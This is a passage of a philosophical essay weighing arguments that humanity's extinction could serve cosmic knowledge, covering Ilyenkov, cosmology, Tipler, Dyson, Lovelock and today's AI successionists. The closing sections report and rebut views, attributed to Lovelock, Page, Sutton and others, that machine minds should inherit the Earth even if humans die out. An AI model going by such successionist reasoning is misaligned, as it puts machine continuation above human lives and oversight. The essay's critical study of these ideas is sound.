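This is a problem for Ilyenkov's claim that humanity's death is inevitable. He thought people might well survive the cold, because even frozen matter holds endless energy, and that only the fire was certain to kill them. Yet on his hypothesis the fire happens only if thinking beings light it, so the death he called unavoidable depends on somebody's choice. He did allow that cold or a collision might destroy humanity in some cases, and he also relied on the general principle that finite things perish.

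### What physics makes of the fire and the cycles

The chain reaction would not work, for reasons physicists already knew in the 1950s. Einstein's 1905 equation limits the energy in a particle at rest to an amount set by its mass, and simpler particles can have very little mass. Turning an electron entirely into energy would yield about a four-hundredth of what one uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Some nuclei, such as iron, take energy to split instead of releasing it.

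Heat death is also a different problem from the one Ilyenkov tried to solve. A universe in that state still has energy but lacks usable differences. Matter that could still explode would not have reached heat death yet, and the explosion would use up some of the remaining differences.

Ilyenkov's reason for expecting a renewal has weakened too. He argued that an infinitely old universe would have run down by now if nothing restored it. Astronomers have since found strong evidence that the universe has been expanding from a hot, dense state for about 13.8 billion years. Stars still shine because 13.8 billion years is not long enough for them all to burn out. No one knows what, if anything, came before the hot state.

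The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) describes several possible endings for the universe, including heat death and a "big crunch", in which expansion reverses and everything falls back together. The outcome depends largely on dark energy, the unidentified cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Schilling (2026) explains in *Dark energy could be fading* that endless expansion remains the conventional view, but new data hint at a remote possibility of a crunch.

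Data mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, suggest that dark energy has recently weakened. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model of weakening dark energy to these data and found a 93.8 per cent probability that the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. That figure holds only if the model is right, and it depends on the analysis's starting assumptions. In the version of the model that fits best, the universe doesn't collapse. The calculation doesn't establish when a collapse would begin. With the project's first-year data, leaving out 194 nearby exploding stars removed most of the evidence that dark energy changes at all, although the three-year data favour a change even without any exploding stars. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) also finds that the universe will collapse, using a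 different model, but cautions that the observations need checking.

If the universe is going to collapse, the collapse will compress and heat all matter, so Ilyenkov's thinkers would not need to start the fire themselves. If it is heading for heat death, they would be unable to start it. Whether thought could continue forever in a cold universe is a separate question about the limits of information processing.

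A crunch might lead to a new expansion, and so on forever. Richard Tolman saw the main obstacle in the 1930s. Entropy keeps growing while a universe contracts, so each cycle would start more disordered than the last. Black holes left over from one cycle are especially troublesome, because they would make the next beginning very uneven. To solve this, Anna Ijjas and Paul Steinhardt have proposed that the universe grows enormously from one cycle to the next, which would dilute the disorder.

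*Geodesic Completeness in General Cosmological Scenarios* (Kinney, 2026) proves that their model can't extend for ever into the past, because some possible paths through it, traced backwards, end after a finite time. *Cyclic Cosmology and Geodesic Completeness* (Kinney and Stein, 2021) had reached the same result for every bouncing universe that gets rid of entropy by growing. But *Geodesically complete cyclic cosmologies and entropy* (Pavlović and Sossich, 2023) argues that nobody properly understands what entropy means for the universe as a whole, and that some cyclic models can both avoid the entropy problem and have no beginning.

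Kinney's proof doesn't rule out cycles that continue forever into the future. But Ilyenkov also needed an endless past, because he thought a beginning would require a god. However the dispute is resolved, the process that restarts the universe in these models is physical and doesn't require any minds.

### A hundred years or a hundred million

Many people who have never heard of Ilyenkov find the argument from inevitability persuasive. They reason that humanity will end one day whatever anyone does, so ending sooner would be no great loss if it did some good.

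Suppose the population stays at eight billion and people live for 80 years on average. About 100 million people are then born each year. If humanity dies out in 100 years, ten billion more people will be born, and some of this year's babies will live to see the end. If it dies out in 100 million years, ten thousand trillion more people will be born, a million times as many. That end is further from us than we are from the last dinosaurs, which died out about 66 million years ago.

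Humanity will end whether it is ended early or left to end later, so the certainty of its end can't show that the two are equally good. The difference depends on how much would be lost by ending early. If humanity were certain to die out in 101 years, ending it in 100 would take away only one year, though it would still involve killing everyone alive. The loss is small in that case because the natural end is near, not merely because it is certain.

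The date does not have to be known either. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand every century, extinction would be practically certain in the long run, but the average wait would be about 100,000 years, a thousand times longer than the century in the first case.

Suppose that extinction could do some good, for example by starting Ilyenkov's fire. If it would do the same good whenever it happened, humanity could live out its 100 million years first and would gain nothing by hurrying. If the opportunity existed only during the next century, the good would have to be worth more than the 99,999,900 years that humanity gave up to achieve it. That loss is finite because extinction is inevitable, but it could still be far too large.

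The number of births will not persuade anyone who holds an equivalence view and counts only the dying. But the defender of the self-knowledge argument also values knowledge, and humanity would have spent those 99,999,900 years doing research. By her own standard, early extinction would have to make up for an enormous number of lost discoveries.

Owners sometimes strip an old ship and sink it to make an artificial reef. The ship was going to be scrapped anyway, and now fish live in it, so this is a better end. A new ferry will also be scrap in forty years, but nobody thinks this entitles the company to sink it on its first crossing, let alone with passengers on board.

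The reef does support one part of Ilyenkov's idea, that an unavoidable end can be better if it achieves something. If astronomers discovered an unstoppable threat that would kill everyone in fifty years, people could use the time to build an archive on the Moon, in case anyone ever found it. That would be better than leaving nothing, and nobody would die sooner because of it.

It might even be reasonable to accept a slightly earlier death. The last few survivors, with fuel for one more week, might agree to use it to transmit what humanity had learned instead of keeping warm. This leaves open whether some of them could decide for the others. If Ilyenkov's physics had been right, his thinkers could have been in a similar position, giving up the short, cold remainder of their lives so that others could live. But he also wanted them to act at the peak of their powers, and the more good years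 they had ahead, the harder the sacrifice would be to defend.

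## Can knowledge grow without limit, and must our species die for it?

Ilyenkov's thinkers lose everything they know in the fire they start. Two other writers hoped that knowledge would survive the end of humanity. Teilhard expected human minds to join together and pass out of time. Frank Tipler, a professor of mathematical physics at Tulane University, expected knowledge to keep growing forever inside the physical universe. He also wrote that our species must die for this to happen, which is close to premise 4.

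### Teilhard's passage out of time

In *The End of the Species*, an essay dated 9 December 1952, Teilhard de Chardin tried to explain why people in the twentieth century were so gloomy. In his account, Darwin had taught them that species change, which gave humanity something to look forward to, but then they learned that species also die out. He wrote that people comfort themselves by saying that such a clever species might last far longer than the usual tens of millions of years, or that it could move to another planet once it had exhausted this one. He called these consolations "intolerable", partly because they only put off the end and partly because he thought humanity was heading somewhere else.

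Other species branch out as they evolve, but Teilhard thought that humanity alone converges, as technology and shared thought draw people closer together. He regarded this convergence as literally evolution. He expected minds to become so united that they would pass into an existence outside time and space, so the end of a thinking species would be "not disintegration and death, but a new break-through and a re-birth". People would keep their individuality, because he held that true union makes them more distinct. In a passage from 1924, which closes the collection *The Future of Mankind*, he compared the final state to an ocean in which each drop would "still be conscious of being itself".

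The evidence for this is thin. People have become more connected, but that is no reason to expect them to leave time and space. Teilhard also recommended the idea because it would counteract pessimism, which shows at most that believing it is useful.

Teilhard's prophecy doesn't support the self-knowledge argument even if it is true, because humanity itself makes the passage. In the 1924 version, each person must say yes or no to God. If someone killed everybody beforehand, nobody would be left to converge, so a follower of Teilhard has a strong reason to keep humanity alive.

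### Tipler's conditions for endless life

Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, borrowed Teilhard's name for the final convergence. ("Eschaton" is the theologians' word for the last things.) But he relied on endless time and expansion through space, two comforts that Teilhard had rejected. He defined life as a kind of information processing, so that a mind is a program that runs on a brain and could run on something else. He wrote that loving and worshipping matter more than eating but still require food, and that they require information processing in the same way, so he didn't mean that people are only calculators.

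He then set three conditions for life to continue for ever:

- Information processing must continue, along at least one path through space and time, until time ends.
- The total amount of information processed must be infinite, counting only results that could be sent to that path.
- The amount of information stored must be able to grow without limit.

The last condition is meant to prevent repetition. A machine with three bits of memory has only eight possible states, so the ninth state it enters must be one it has been in before. A mind with a fixed memory would likewise eventually repeat the same thoughts over and over.

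Whether thinkers can process infinitely many bits depends on their energy supply. Storing a bit irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy, which rises with temperature. (One sentence in Tipler's article states this relationship backwards, but he uses it correctly in his argument.) If P is the power used for thinking and T is the temperature, the number of bits thinkers can process is at most proportional to ∫ (P/T) dt, or power divided by temperature, added up over all future time. Tipler's condition is that this integral must be infinite.

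Processing an unlimited number of bits doesn't require infinite energy. Suppose a civilisation uses half its fuel in one era, a quarter in the next, an eighth in the one after that, and so on, so that it never uses more than it started with. If the temperature also halves from each era to the next, each era's fuel is enough to process the same number of bits, and there are infinitely many eras. *Universe creation on a computer* makes the same point about a universe that expands and cools for ever.

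A collapsing universe instead gets hotter without limit, so each bit takes more and more energy, and it has only a finite amount of clock time left. Tipler replied that such a universe usually contracts at different rates in different directions, which makes its radiation hotter in some directions than in others. Engines can run on a temperature difference, and he calculated that this one would supply enough energy for infinitely many thoughts. The thoughts would have to come faster and faster. If there were an hour left, the next thought might take half an hour, the one after it a quarter of an hour, and so on, so the thinkers would never experience a last one.

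Tipler predicted that our universe must be closed, meaning that it is finite in size and will eventually collapse. He ruled out endless expansion because a living system would have to spread over ever greater distances, and sending signals across it would take more and more energy. He also ruled out most collapsing universes, because they have event horizons, boundaries beyond which signals can never reach a given observer. In the rare kind without horizons, everything stays in contact until the end and all paths meet in one final point. Life could survive there only by spreading through the whole universe.

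Tipler derived these predictions by assuming that the universe can sustain life for ever. He admitted that no experiment had yet confirmed the theory, and he defended the assumption as more beautiful than its rivals. *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory* (Birtel, 1995), a defence by a mathematician at Tipler's university, also treats endless life as the theory's basic postulate.

### A universe that knows itself

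In this theory, life has taken over all matter by the end and has nothing outside itself to study. Tipler concluded that the Omega Point knows everything that can be known about the physical universe "and hence about itself".

This would make the strong reading of cosmic self-knowledge much more plausible. So far the universe has been like the library building, which can't receive or use what its reader learns. But if there are no horizons and a single network of minds controls all matter, whatever one part discovers can reach every other part and change what it does, so the universe could become a knower.

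However, no one would ever know everything. The Omega Point is the boundary where time ends, and at every moment before it life has stored only a finite amount of knowledge. According to the theory, that amount eventually passes any finite limit.

### Why humans would have to go

Tipler wrote that "we must die", as individuals and as a species, so that our civilisation might live. His first reason was that the temperature would rise without limit near the end of the universe, and human bodies could not survive it. His second was that the human brain has a limited capacity. He put this at about 10¹⁵ bits, enough for roughly a thousand years of experience, and inferred that if progress never stops, the most advanced minds must one day belong to another species. He guessed that computers would come next, followed by their own successors.

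The heat would kill any remaining humans whether or not their deaths helped anyone, and Tipler thought a closed universe would last at least another hundred billion years. His argument from human limits also fails, because it may show that the most advanced minds won't be human, but it doesn't show that humans must be extinct. Bacteria have shared the Earth with more complex creatures for over a billion years. Calling the later minds our "heirs" makes our extinction seem necessary, because people usually inherit only after someone has died.

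To fill the gap, a defender would have to show that human survival would obstruct the growth of knowledge. On this theory, life must eventually take over all matter, which might include ours, but sparing the Earth would make almost no difference. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, estimated that the matter and energy of the visible universe would make about 10²⁸ Earths. He also pointed out that the Sun will have vaporised the Earth within six billion years anyway. The theory does not require anyone to convert today's biosphere.

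The 2007 paper also gives a milder reason for expecting no *Homo sapiens* in the far future. It quotes Darwin's remark that no living species will pass on its likeness unaltered. Our distant descendants could evolve to look nothing like us without anyone having to kill us to make room for them.

Tipler wrote in 1989 that the death of the human species is an evil "only for a racist value system" and compared it to a change in humanity's average skin colour. But he explicitly set aside the deaths of individual people, and the comparison depends on that. A population's average skin colour can change through births without anyone being killed, but a government that brought about the same change by killing people would be committing genocide.

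He did not want to exchange people for knowledge either. He expected far-future minds to seek total knowledge and to reconstruct everyone who had ever lived as part of that search. He believed a perfect simulation of a person is that person. He also wrote that visiting a Nazi death camp had strengthened his conviction that nothing is uglier than extermination.

A killer cannot be sure that his victims will get their lives back. The philosopher Antony Flew, whom Tipler quotes, objected that even a perfect replica of a person is somebody else, just as one identical twin is not the other. If Flew is right, making a replica would not bring a victim back. Even if he is wrong, Tipler's own theory makes the victims' return depend on the Omega Point's choice, which no one today can guarantee.

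### Thinking in the cold

The physicist Freeman Dyson hoped the universe would expand for ever, because the idea of a collapsing one gave him claustrophobia. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) assumed that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised rather than what it is made of, so life could move into colder and colder bodies. He also assumed that a creature at half the temperature would think half as fast. It would then use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

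Cooling alone would not be enough, because halving the temperature cuts the heat a body can radiate to an eighth. Below a certain point, the creature would produce waste heat faster than it could get rid of it. Dyson's solution was for life to think in bursts and hibernate in between while its radiators shed the built-up heat. A society as complex as present-day humanity could then have infinitely many thoughts, using in total about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

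Memory was a harder problem, because a digital memory needs atoms and a society with finite material has only so many. Dyson suggested recording information in something like the angle between two stars, which later generations could measure more and more exactly as the universe expanded. The capacity of such a memory grows only with the logarithm of time, so it gains the same amount each time the universe becomes ten times older. Knowledge could still grow without limit, but more and more slowly.

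Dyson relied on an expanding universe and Tipler on a collapsing one, and each ruled out the other's kind. Dyson calculated that life in an evenly collapsing universe would need infinite energy to have infinite experience, whereas Tipler thought an uneven collapse could provide that energy. Tipler credited Dyson with noticing the problem of signalling in an expanding universe, but Dyson concluded in his lectures that communication there could continue for ever.

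In 1998 astronomers announced that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never changes. Krauss and Starkman calculated in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that, with such a constant, observers here could no longer detect anything outside our local supercluster of galaxies after a little over two trillion years. Without old records, they could know less about the universe as a whole than we do.

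Such a universe also never cools completely. An event horizon surrounds every observer and produces faint radiation at a fixed temperature. Life could stay colder than that only by spending energy on refrigeration, so Dyson's scheme fails. Krauss and Starkman argued that hibernation would not work in any universe that expands for ever, because the sleepers would need an alarm clock. The clock would use energy and eventually break, and nobody would be awake to repair it.

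They concluded that any civilisation can perform only a finite number of computations unless it can use strong gravity to reach new universes, which they considered far more speculative. *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* also used the cosmological constant to argue against the hypothesis that intelligent life, once it appears, never dies out. That hypothesis comes from Tipler and John Barrow's 1986 book, which Lovelock later drew on.

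### What one bit costs

Computers that never erase anything can in principle run on as little energy as their builders like, provided they run slowly enough. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) calls this option "highly promising" for a civilisation that wants to last for ever. But once a finite memory is full, recording something new means erasing something old. A mind might still shuffle the same data for ever without erasing any, as Krauss and Starkman allowed, but its knowledge would not grow, and they refused to call that life.

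Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Krauss and Starkman put the horizon 1.7 × 10²⁶ metres away. The standard formula for the horizon's temperature is T = ħc/(2πkR), where R is that distance, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The last row of the table is for a case in which the whole mass of the Sun is turned into energy and used to erase bits.

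| | Room temperature | Cosmic horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 300 K | 2.1 × 10⁻³⁰ K |
| Minimum cost of erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵³ J |
| Bits erased with the Sun's mass | 6 × 10⁶⁷ | 9 × 10⁹⁹ |

The same fuel powers about 10³² times as many thoughts at the lower temperature, but the universe will take more than a trillion years to cool that far. A civilisation that cared only about the total number of its thoughts would therefore save its fuel and wait, and would have no reason to rush to remove anyone from the Earth this century.

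If T can never fall below the horizon's temperature, Tipler's integral, ∫ (P/T) dt, can't exceed the total energy divided by that temperature. The energy within reach is finite, so the number of bits is too.

### Could the universe still collapse?

Tipler accepted in his 2007 paper that if the universe's expansion accelerates for ever, intelligent life will die out and his theory is false, but he argued that our descendants will stop the acceleration. He attributed it to the surplus of matter over antimatter, which he said keeps the Higgs field, the field that gives particles their mass, out of its lowest energy state. He predicted that future civilisations will want to turn matter entirely into energy, because fusing hydrogen releases only 0.7 per cent of the energy it contains. As they use up the matter, the field will settle into its lowest energy state, the acceleration will stop, and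 the universe will collapse. Nobody can travel much further than 10 billion light years, so other species must be doing the same everywhere else.

By then Tipler claimed that the laws of physics require endless life, which he had earlier assumed. He argued that black holes in an ever-expanding universe would evaporate completely and destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. According to Tipler, the astronomer Martin Rees objected that many physicists reject this reasoning. There are also other proposals for how the information might survive, and there is no independent evidence that dark energy depends on the surplus of matter.

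Pannenberg (1995), the theologian whose questions Tipler had set out to answer in 1989, was a sympathetic reader but did not need the collapse. In his review, *Breaking a Taboo*, he called it a "controverted question" and said that theology has its own reasons to hope for resurrection.

Dark energy might change on its own. Physicists describe it by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always −1. To look for change, they usually fit the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe compared with today. Here w₀ is today's value of w, and wₐ is zero if w doesn't change.

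In 2025 researchers combined the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument's map of 14 million galaxies with observations of exploding stars and the microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. *$\Lambda$CDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that the result differed from a cosmological constant by 4.2 sigma. Chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in 37,000 tries. Physicists usually wait for five sigma, a probability of less than one in a million, before claiming a discovery.

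The case for changing dark energy has since weakened but hasn't gone away. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists results from before and after astronomers recalibrated their measurements of the exploding stars. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) reports that two of the three samples of these stars, when combined with the other data, now give a preference for change of less than three sigma. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) merges two large samples and finds that the stars alone are consistent with unchanging dark energy. Adding the other data brings back the preference for change, with w₀ at about −0.86 and wₐ at about −0.60. The galaxies and the microwave background alone give a preference of about three sigma, according to *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026).

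Experts interpret these numbers differently. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) mentions one analysis that finds no evidence of change. Schilling, however, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

Even proof that dark energy is weakening would not show that the universe will collapse. If dark energy faded to nothing in a universe without overall curvature, gravity would slow the expansion but never stop it. A collapse would require dark energy to become negative and pull inward, or space to be curved in the right way. The formula for w summarises what astronomers have seen so far and can't be trusted to predict the next hundred billion years. Tipler would also need the rare kind of collapse without event horizons. Fading dark energy might help Dyson more, since the horizon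 would no longer set a fixed minimum temperature, but he would still face Krauss and Starkman's objections about energy, memory and alarm clocks.

### Infinite and finite payoffs

Infinite knowledge would seem to make the self-knowledge argument unbeatable. An infinite gain outweighs any finite loss, even if the chance of getting it is tiny, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue that it is wise to bet on God.

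But the defender must compare a future without humans to one with them. If knowledge can grow without limit in both, killing everyone doesn't make a finite total infinite. Machines that spent a million years looking after humans would make their discoveries later, but they would still have endless time. Unlimited resources would also leave plenty of room for people. Tipler thought that reviving all the dead and keeping them for ever would eventually take only a tiny share of the available computing power.

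If even a small chance of infinite knowledge justified killing everyone, a small chance that humans are needed to reach it would also justify keeping everyone alive. Perhaps only humans, or minds that humans have yet to build, could ever gain that knowledge.

The defender of extinction has a stronger case if resources are limited, because humans then use resources that other knowers could have had. But the gain from removing humans is also finite in that case, so she has to estimate it and show that it outweighs the loss of human lives. Given the physics, the total is more likely to be finite, so she can't avoid this comparison by appealing to infinity.

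But a finite total doesn't make knowledge worthless. Birtel wrote that a universe that ended up without intelligent life would be the strongest argument imaginable for nihilism. Yet a woman who learns Greek at eighty and reads Homer before she dies hasn't wasted her time, even if nobody remembers it a century later. If knowledge had to last forever to be worth anything, whatever humanity's successors learned before the universe ran down would be worthless too, and a defender of extinction couldn't use it to justify the loss of human lives.

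## Should machine minds inherit the work of understanding, and the Earth with it?

If knowledge can be worth having without lasting for ever, it matters who will have it in the meantime. James Lovelock (1919–2022) thought it would soon be machines, as he argued in *Novacene* (2019), written with the journalist Bryan Appleyard. In the 1970s, he and the biologist Lynn Margulis had developed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that the Earth behaves like a single organism that keeps itself fit for life. In an interview, Powell's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, he admitted that he had written *Novacene* partly to support his family.

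### What Lovelock expected

Lovelock believed that human beings are the only creatures anywhere who understand the cosmos. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, takes up the physicist Enrico Fermi's 1950 question of where the aliens are, if they exist. Lovelock argued that any earlier civilisation would have built intelligent machines, which by now would be everywhere and easy for astronomers to detect.

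But astronomers would also see an empty sky if other civilisations had built such machines and then died out along with them, and in that case the silence would be a warning. The astronomer Seth Shostak, who disagrees with Lovelock, told Powell in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that most advanced intelligence in the universe is probably synthetic already. If he is right, the universe's knowledge of itself hardly depends on what humans do.

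Lovelock next forecast the arrival of what he called cyborgs, by which he meant beings made entirely of engineered materials, not people with mechanical parts. They would design and build themselves, starting from the AI systems that people have made. He expected them to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than us, and to "lead the cosmos to self-knowledge". Much of his evidence concerns speed. A single cell takes about a second to respond to light, and he thought a cyborg could do it in a femtosecond, a million million times faster. (It would actually be a thousand times faster than that.) But speed alone doesn't show that successors would know more, since a camera also reacts to light faster than an astronomer does.

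These machines would still need a cool planet. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Lovelock thought that neither humans nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures above about 50 °C. Since living things help regulate the climate, he inferred that the cyborgs would want to keep them and there would be no war.

Later, though, the cyborgs might replace green plants with silicon ones that generate electricity, or with trees that bear batteries, since they don't need oxygen or water. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote. Powell's article mentions the loss of oxygen as a danger to people, but the air holds so much oxygen that people would starve long before they suffocated.

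Lovelock mentioned a purpose only in the last step, and he was very unsure of it. He wrote that by setting the cyborgs free we might create "a small chance" that they will evolve to "complete the purpose of the universe, whatever that may be". He added that the final objective of intelligent life is perhaps to turn the cosmos into information. He also wrote that humans are playing a part in a larger plan *if* Barrow and Tipler are right that the universe exists to produce intelligent life. Someone who doesn't know what the purpose is can't know that fulfilling it would be good, let alone good enough to justify human extinction.

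Lovelock forecast the end of the biological age but didn't ask anyone to die to bring it about. He offered comfort, saying that we should feel "proud as well as sad" about it and that he hoped people and other organic life could enjoy "a peaceful retirement". He came closest to a recommendation when he told readers not to be afraid, but that advice would be hard to follow if the retirement weren't peaceful.

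A review in Resurgence quotes his remark that 300,000 years ago this planet "attained the capacity to know itself". The Earth is a better candidate for self-knowledge than the universe is, because knowledge in one part of the planet can guide the rest. Climate scientists' findings, for example, can change what power stations emit, but knowledge on Earth has no such effect on Andromeda.

The same review quotes Lovelock's claim that we are preparing to hand on "the gift of knowing". Humanity could give machines everything it knows without losing any of it, just as a teacher who explains fractions still understands them. Land is different, because a forest and a field of solar panels can't occupy the same hillside. So an argument for letting machines join in the work of understanding doesn't by itself justify giving them the Earth.

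### How long would the machines need us?

In *Novacene*, Lovelock wrote that the cyborgs will need us "initially at least", and readers have drawn opposite conclusions depending on how much weight they gave those words. The Resurgence reviewer pictured humans and cyborgs living more or less in harmony, and thought this better than extinction. Powell warned that *Homo sapiens* could vanish entirely. The book supports both readings, with coexistence at first and possible extinction later.

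The need would end once the machines had another way to stay cool. Lovelock himself suggested they might cover large areas of the Earth's surface with mirrors, which he thought would be well within their capacity. If so, the forests would protect us only while keeping trees was easier than making mirrors. The shared heat limit is also doubtful. Ordinary computer chips often run hotter than 50 °C, so the limit can't come from the electronics alone, and machines could move somewhere colder, which rainforests can't easily do.

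Even if cyborgs needed organic life, that would not mean they needed people. Plants, plankton and microbes do much of the climate regulation, while Lovelock complained to Powell that humans are heating the planet, partly because there are "just too many of us". A cyborg that wanted a stable climate might therefore keep those organisms and get rid of humans.

Another part of Lovelock's theory gives a longer-lasting reason to keep the biosphere. He could see no way for electronic life to arise from raw chemicals, so he thought organic life had to come first and serve as its "midwife". If he was also right that the rest of the cosmos is lifeless, the Earth's biosphere is the only place from which understanding could start again after an accident.

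Suppose the machines depend on related software, and a single fault stops them all. If people were still around, they might build new machines within decades. If only microbes were left, another species able to understand the universe might take billions of years to evolve, and the brightening Sun might make the Earth uninhabitable before then. If the machines had already cleared the Earth of life, then on Lovelock's assumptions nobody would ever understand anything again. A successor that cared about the universe's self-knowledge would therefore have a reason to keep some organic life for as long as the planet stayed habitable, which Lovelock put at about a billion years. Preferably that would include some people, though not necessarily eight billion.

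### Tsiolkovsky's painless replacement

Lovelock thought machines might one day decide to remake the biosphere. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), the Russian schoolteacher who worked out much of the theory of space rockets, thought it right to replace imperfect life. In *The Monism of the Universe* (1925), he held that every atom can feel, though it feels next to nothing until it becomes part of a living brain. In his view, each atom has a stake in which kinds of body exist because atoms pass between bodies for ever.

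He concluded that advanced beings do good when they painlessly end the primitive life on other planets and settle there themselves. When he asked whether this was cruel, he answered that animals left alone would keep tormenting one another for millions of years, whereas the newcomers could end all that suffering in a few years, or even days, and replace it with happy and rational life. In other writings, he wanted humanity to clear the Earth similarly, by preventing both wild animals and the people he judged defective from having offspring.

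Tsiolkovsky comes much closer than Lovelock to permitting extinction, but his reason is happiness, not knowledge, so his argument resembles Hartmann's. It also depends on his belief that atoms can feel. Otherwise, the animals that disappear gain nothing from the happiness of whoever comes next. Even Tsiolkovsky wanted some wild evolution to continue. He thought advanced beings leave a few planets, including ours, to develop slowly and painfully because such planets may produce something fresh that older civilisations lack.

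### Today's successionists

Successionism is the view that humanity should welcome being replaced by superior artificial minds. Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox in 2026, described its supporters as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label obscures a larger group. Torres argues that many technologists reject successionism yet still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided that the posthumans are transformed human beings. These technologists often hope to be transformed themselves, so they want longer and stranger lives rather than replacement by other beings.

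Google co-founder Larry Page is probably the most powerful person named in these discussions, but the main evidence of his opinion comes from other people. Elon Musk has often described their falling-out, including under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" and then called him a "speciesist". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the word meant Musk cares more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI.

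Musk had a reason to tell the story this way, because he was presenting OpenAI as a charity founded to protect humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk traced its whole existence to Page's insult. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that the jury rejected his suit in May, though the suit concerned what OpenAI's leaders had done, not what Page believed. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a milder account in his book *Life 3.0*, which Landymore describes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Tegmark remembered Page arguing at a party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. One can believe that without being content for everyone to die. Page doesn't mention knowledge in either account.

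Musk now sounds less alarmed. For years he warned that humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace us. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he still has concerns about AI safety. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to the bootloader afterwards. A real computer keeps its bootloader because it needs it again after every shutdown, and humanity, Lovelock's midwife, would be worth keeping for the same reason.

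Richard Sutton has argued for succession at greater length than Page or Musk. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to machines, or to people augmented by them, is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
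2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The fourth step is the least certain. Humans dominate less intelligent animals, but among humans the cleverest people are often not in charge. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to know which succession we would get. He said that someone in Russia in the 1900s who agreed that the tsar had to go would have been wise to ask what came next. Nazis were human too, and our kinship with them would be no reason to trust them with the future.

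Sutton gives separate reasons for expecting the change and for welcoming it. To explain why he welcomes it, he asked listeners to take "the point of view of the universe" and see four great stages: dust and stars, planets, life, and now designed things. Plants and animals copy themselves without knowing how they work, he said, whereas we will understand the minds we design. He also called AI a success in humanity's long effort to understand itself. These claims are the closest he comes to the self-knowledge argument.

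But humans would gain that understanding by building the machines, so nobody would have to disappear afterwards. Sutton's own research programme also makes that understanding less likely. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton predicted that future systems will learn continually from experience. A machine that learns for itself may develop ideas that its designers never gave it and can't easily read, much as parents can have a child without knowing what she will think.

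Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces a passage from David Price's Wall Street Journal interview with Sutton, who said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Landymore quotes Sutton as saying that if we really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, our end would be OK. Sutton didn't claim that we are holding it back. He also compared AI to a child, and asked whether parents would want a button to switch their child off. Most parents wouldn't, but most would expect some protection from an adult son who planned to kill them and take their house.

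Near the end of his conversation with Patel, Sutton qualified his argument by saying that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his first step, that humanity has no common view and nobody speaks for it. If so, nobody can volunteer on humanity's behalf, and a succession that killed everyone would be voluntary only if everyone agreed.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, helped found the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc. In its founding notes, from 2022, he and his co-author argued from thermodynamics that life and intelligence spread because they are good at finding and consuming usable energy, and that people should speed this process up. They professed no special loyalty to biology, and expected that consciousness and intelligence would have to move into other materials to reach the stars. Whether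 anyone has a duty to go along with such a tendency is a separate question. Even if someone does, using more energy doesn't always increase knowledge, since burning a library's books uses energy quickly and can destroy knowledge.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He told the Wall Street Journal, in much coarser language, that creatures with opposable thumbs will not remain the only seat of moral value until the heat death of the universe. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says Faggella believes in a duty to create a superior species and then step aside, a belief Shapiro once shared but now rejects. Shapiro reads Faggella's central term, "potentia", as something like the spark of life. In Spinoza's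 Latin, the word means power, especially a thing's power to act and to keep existing.

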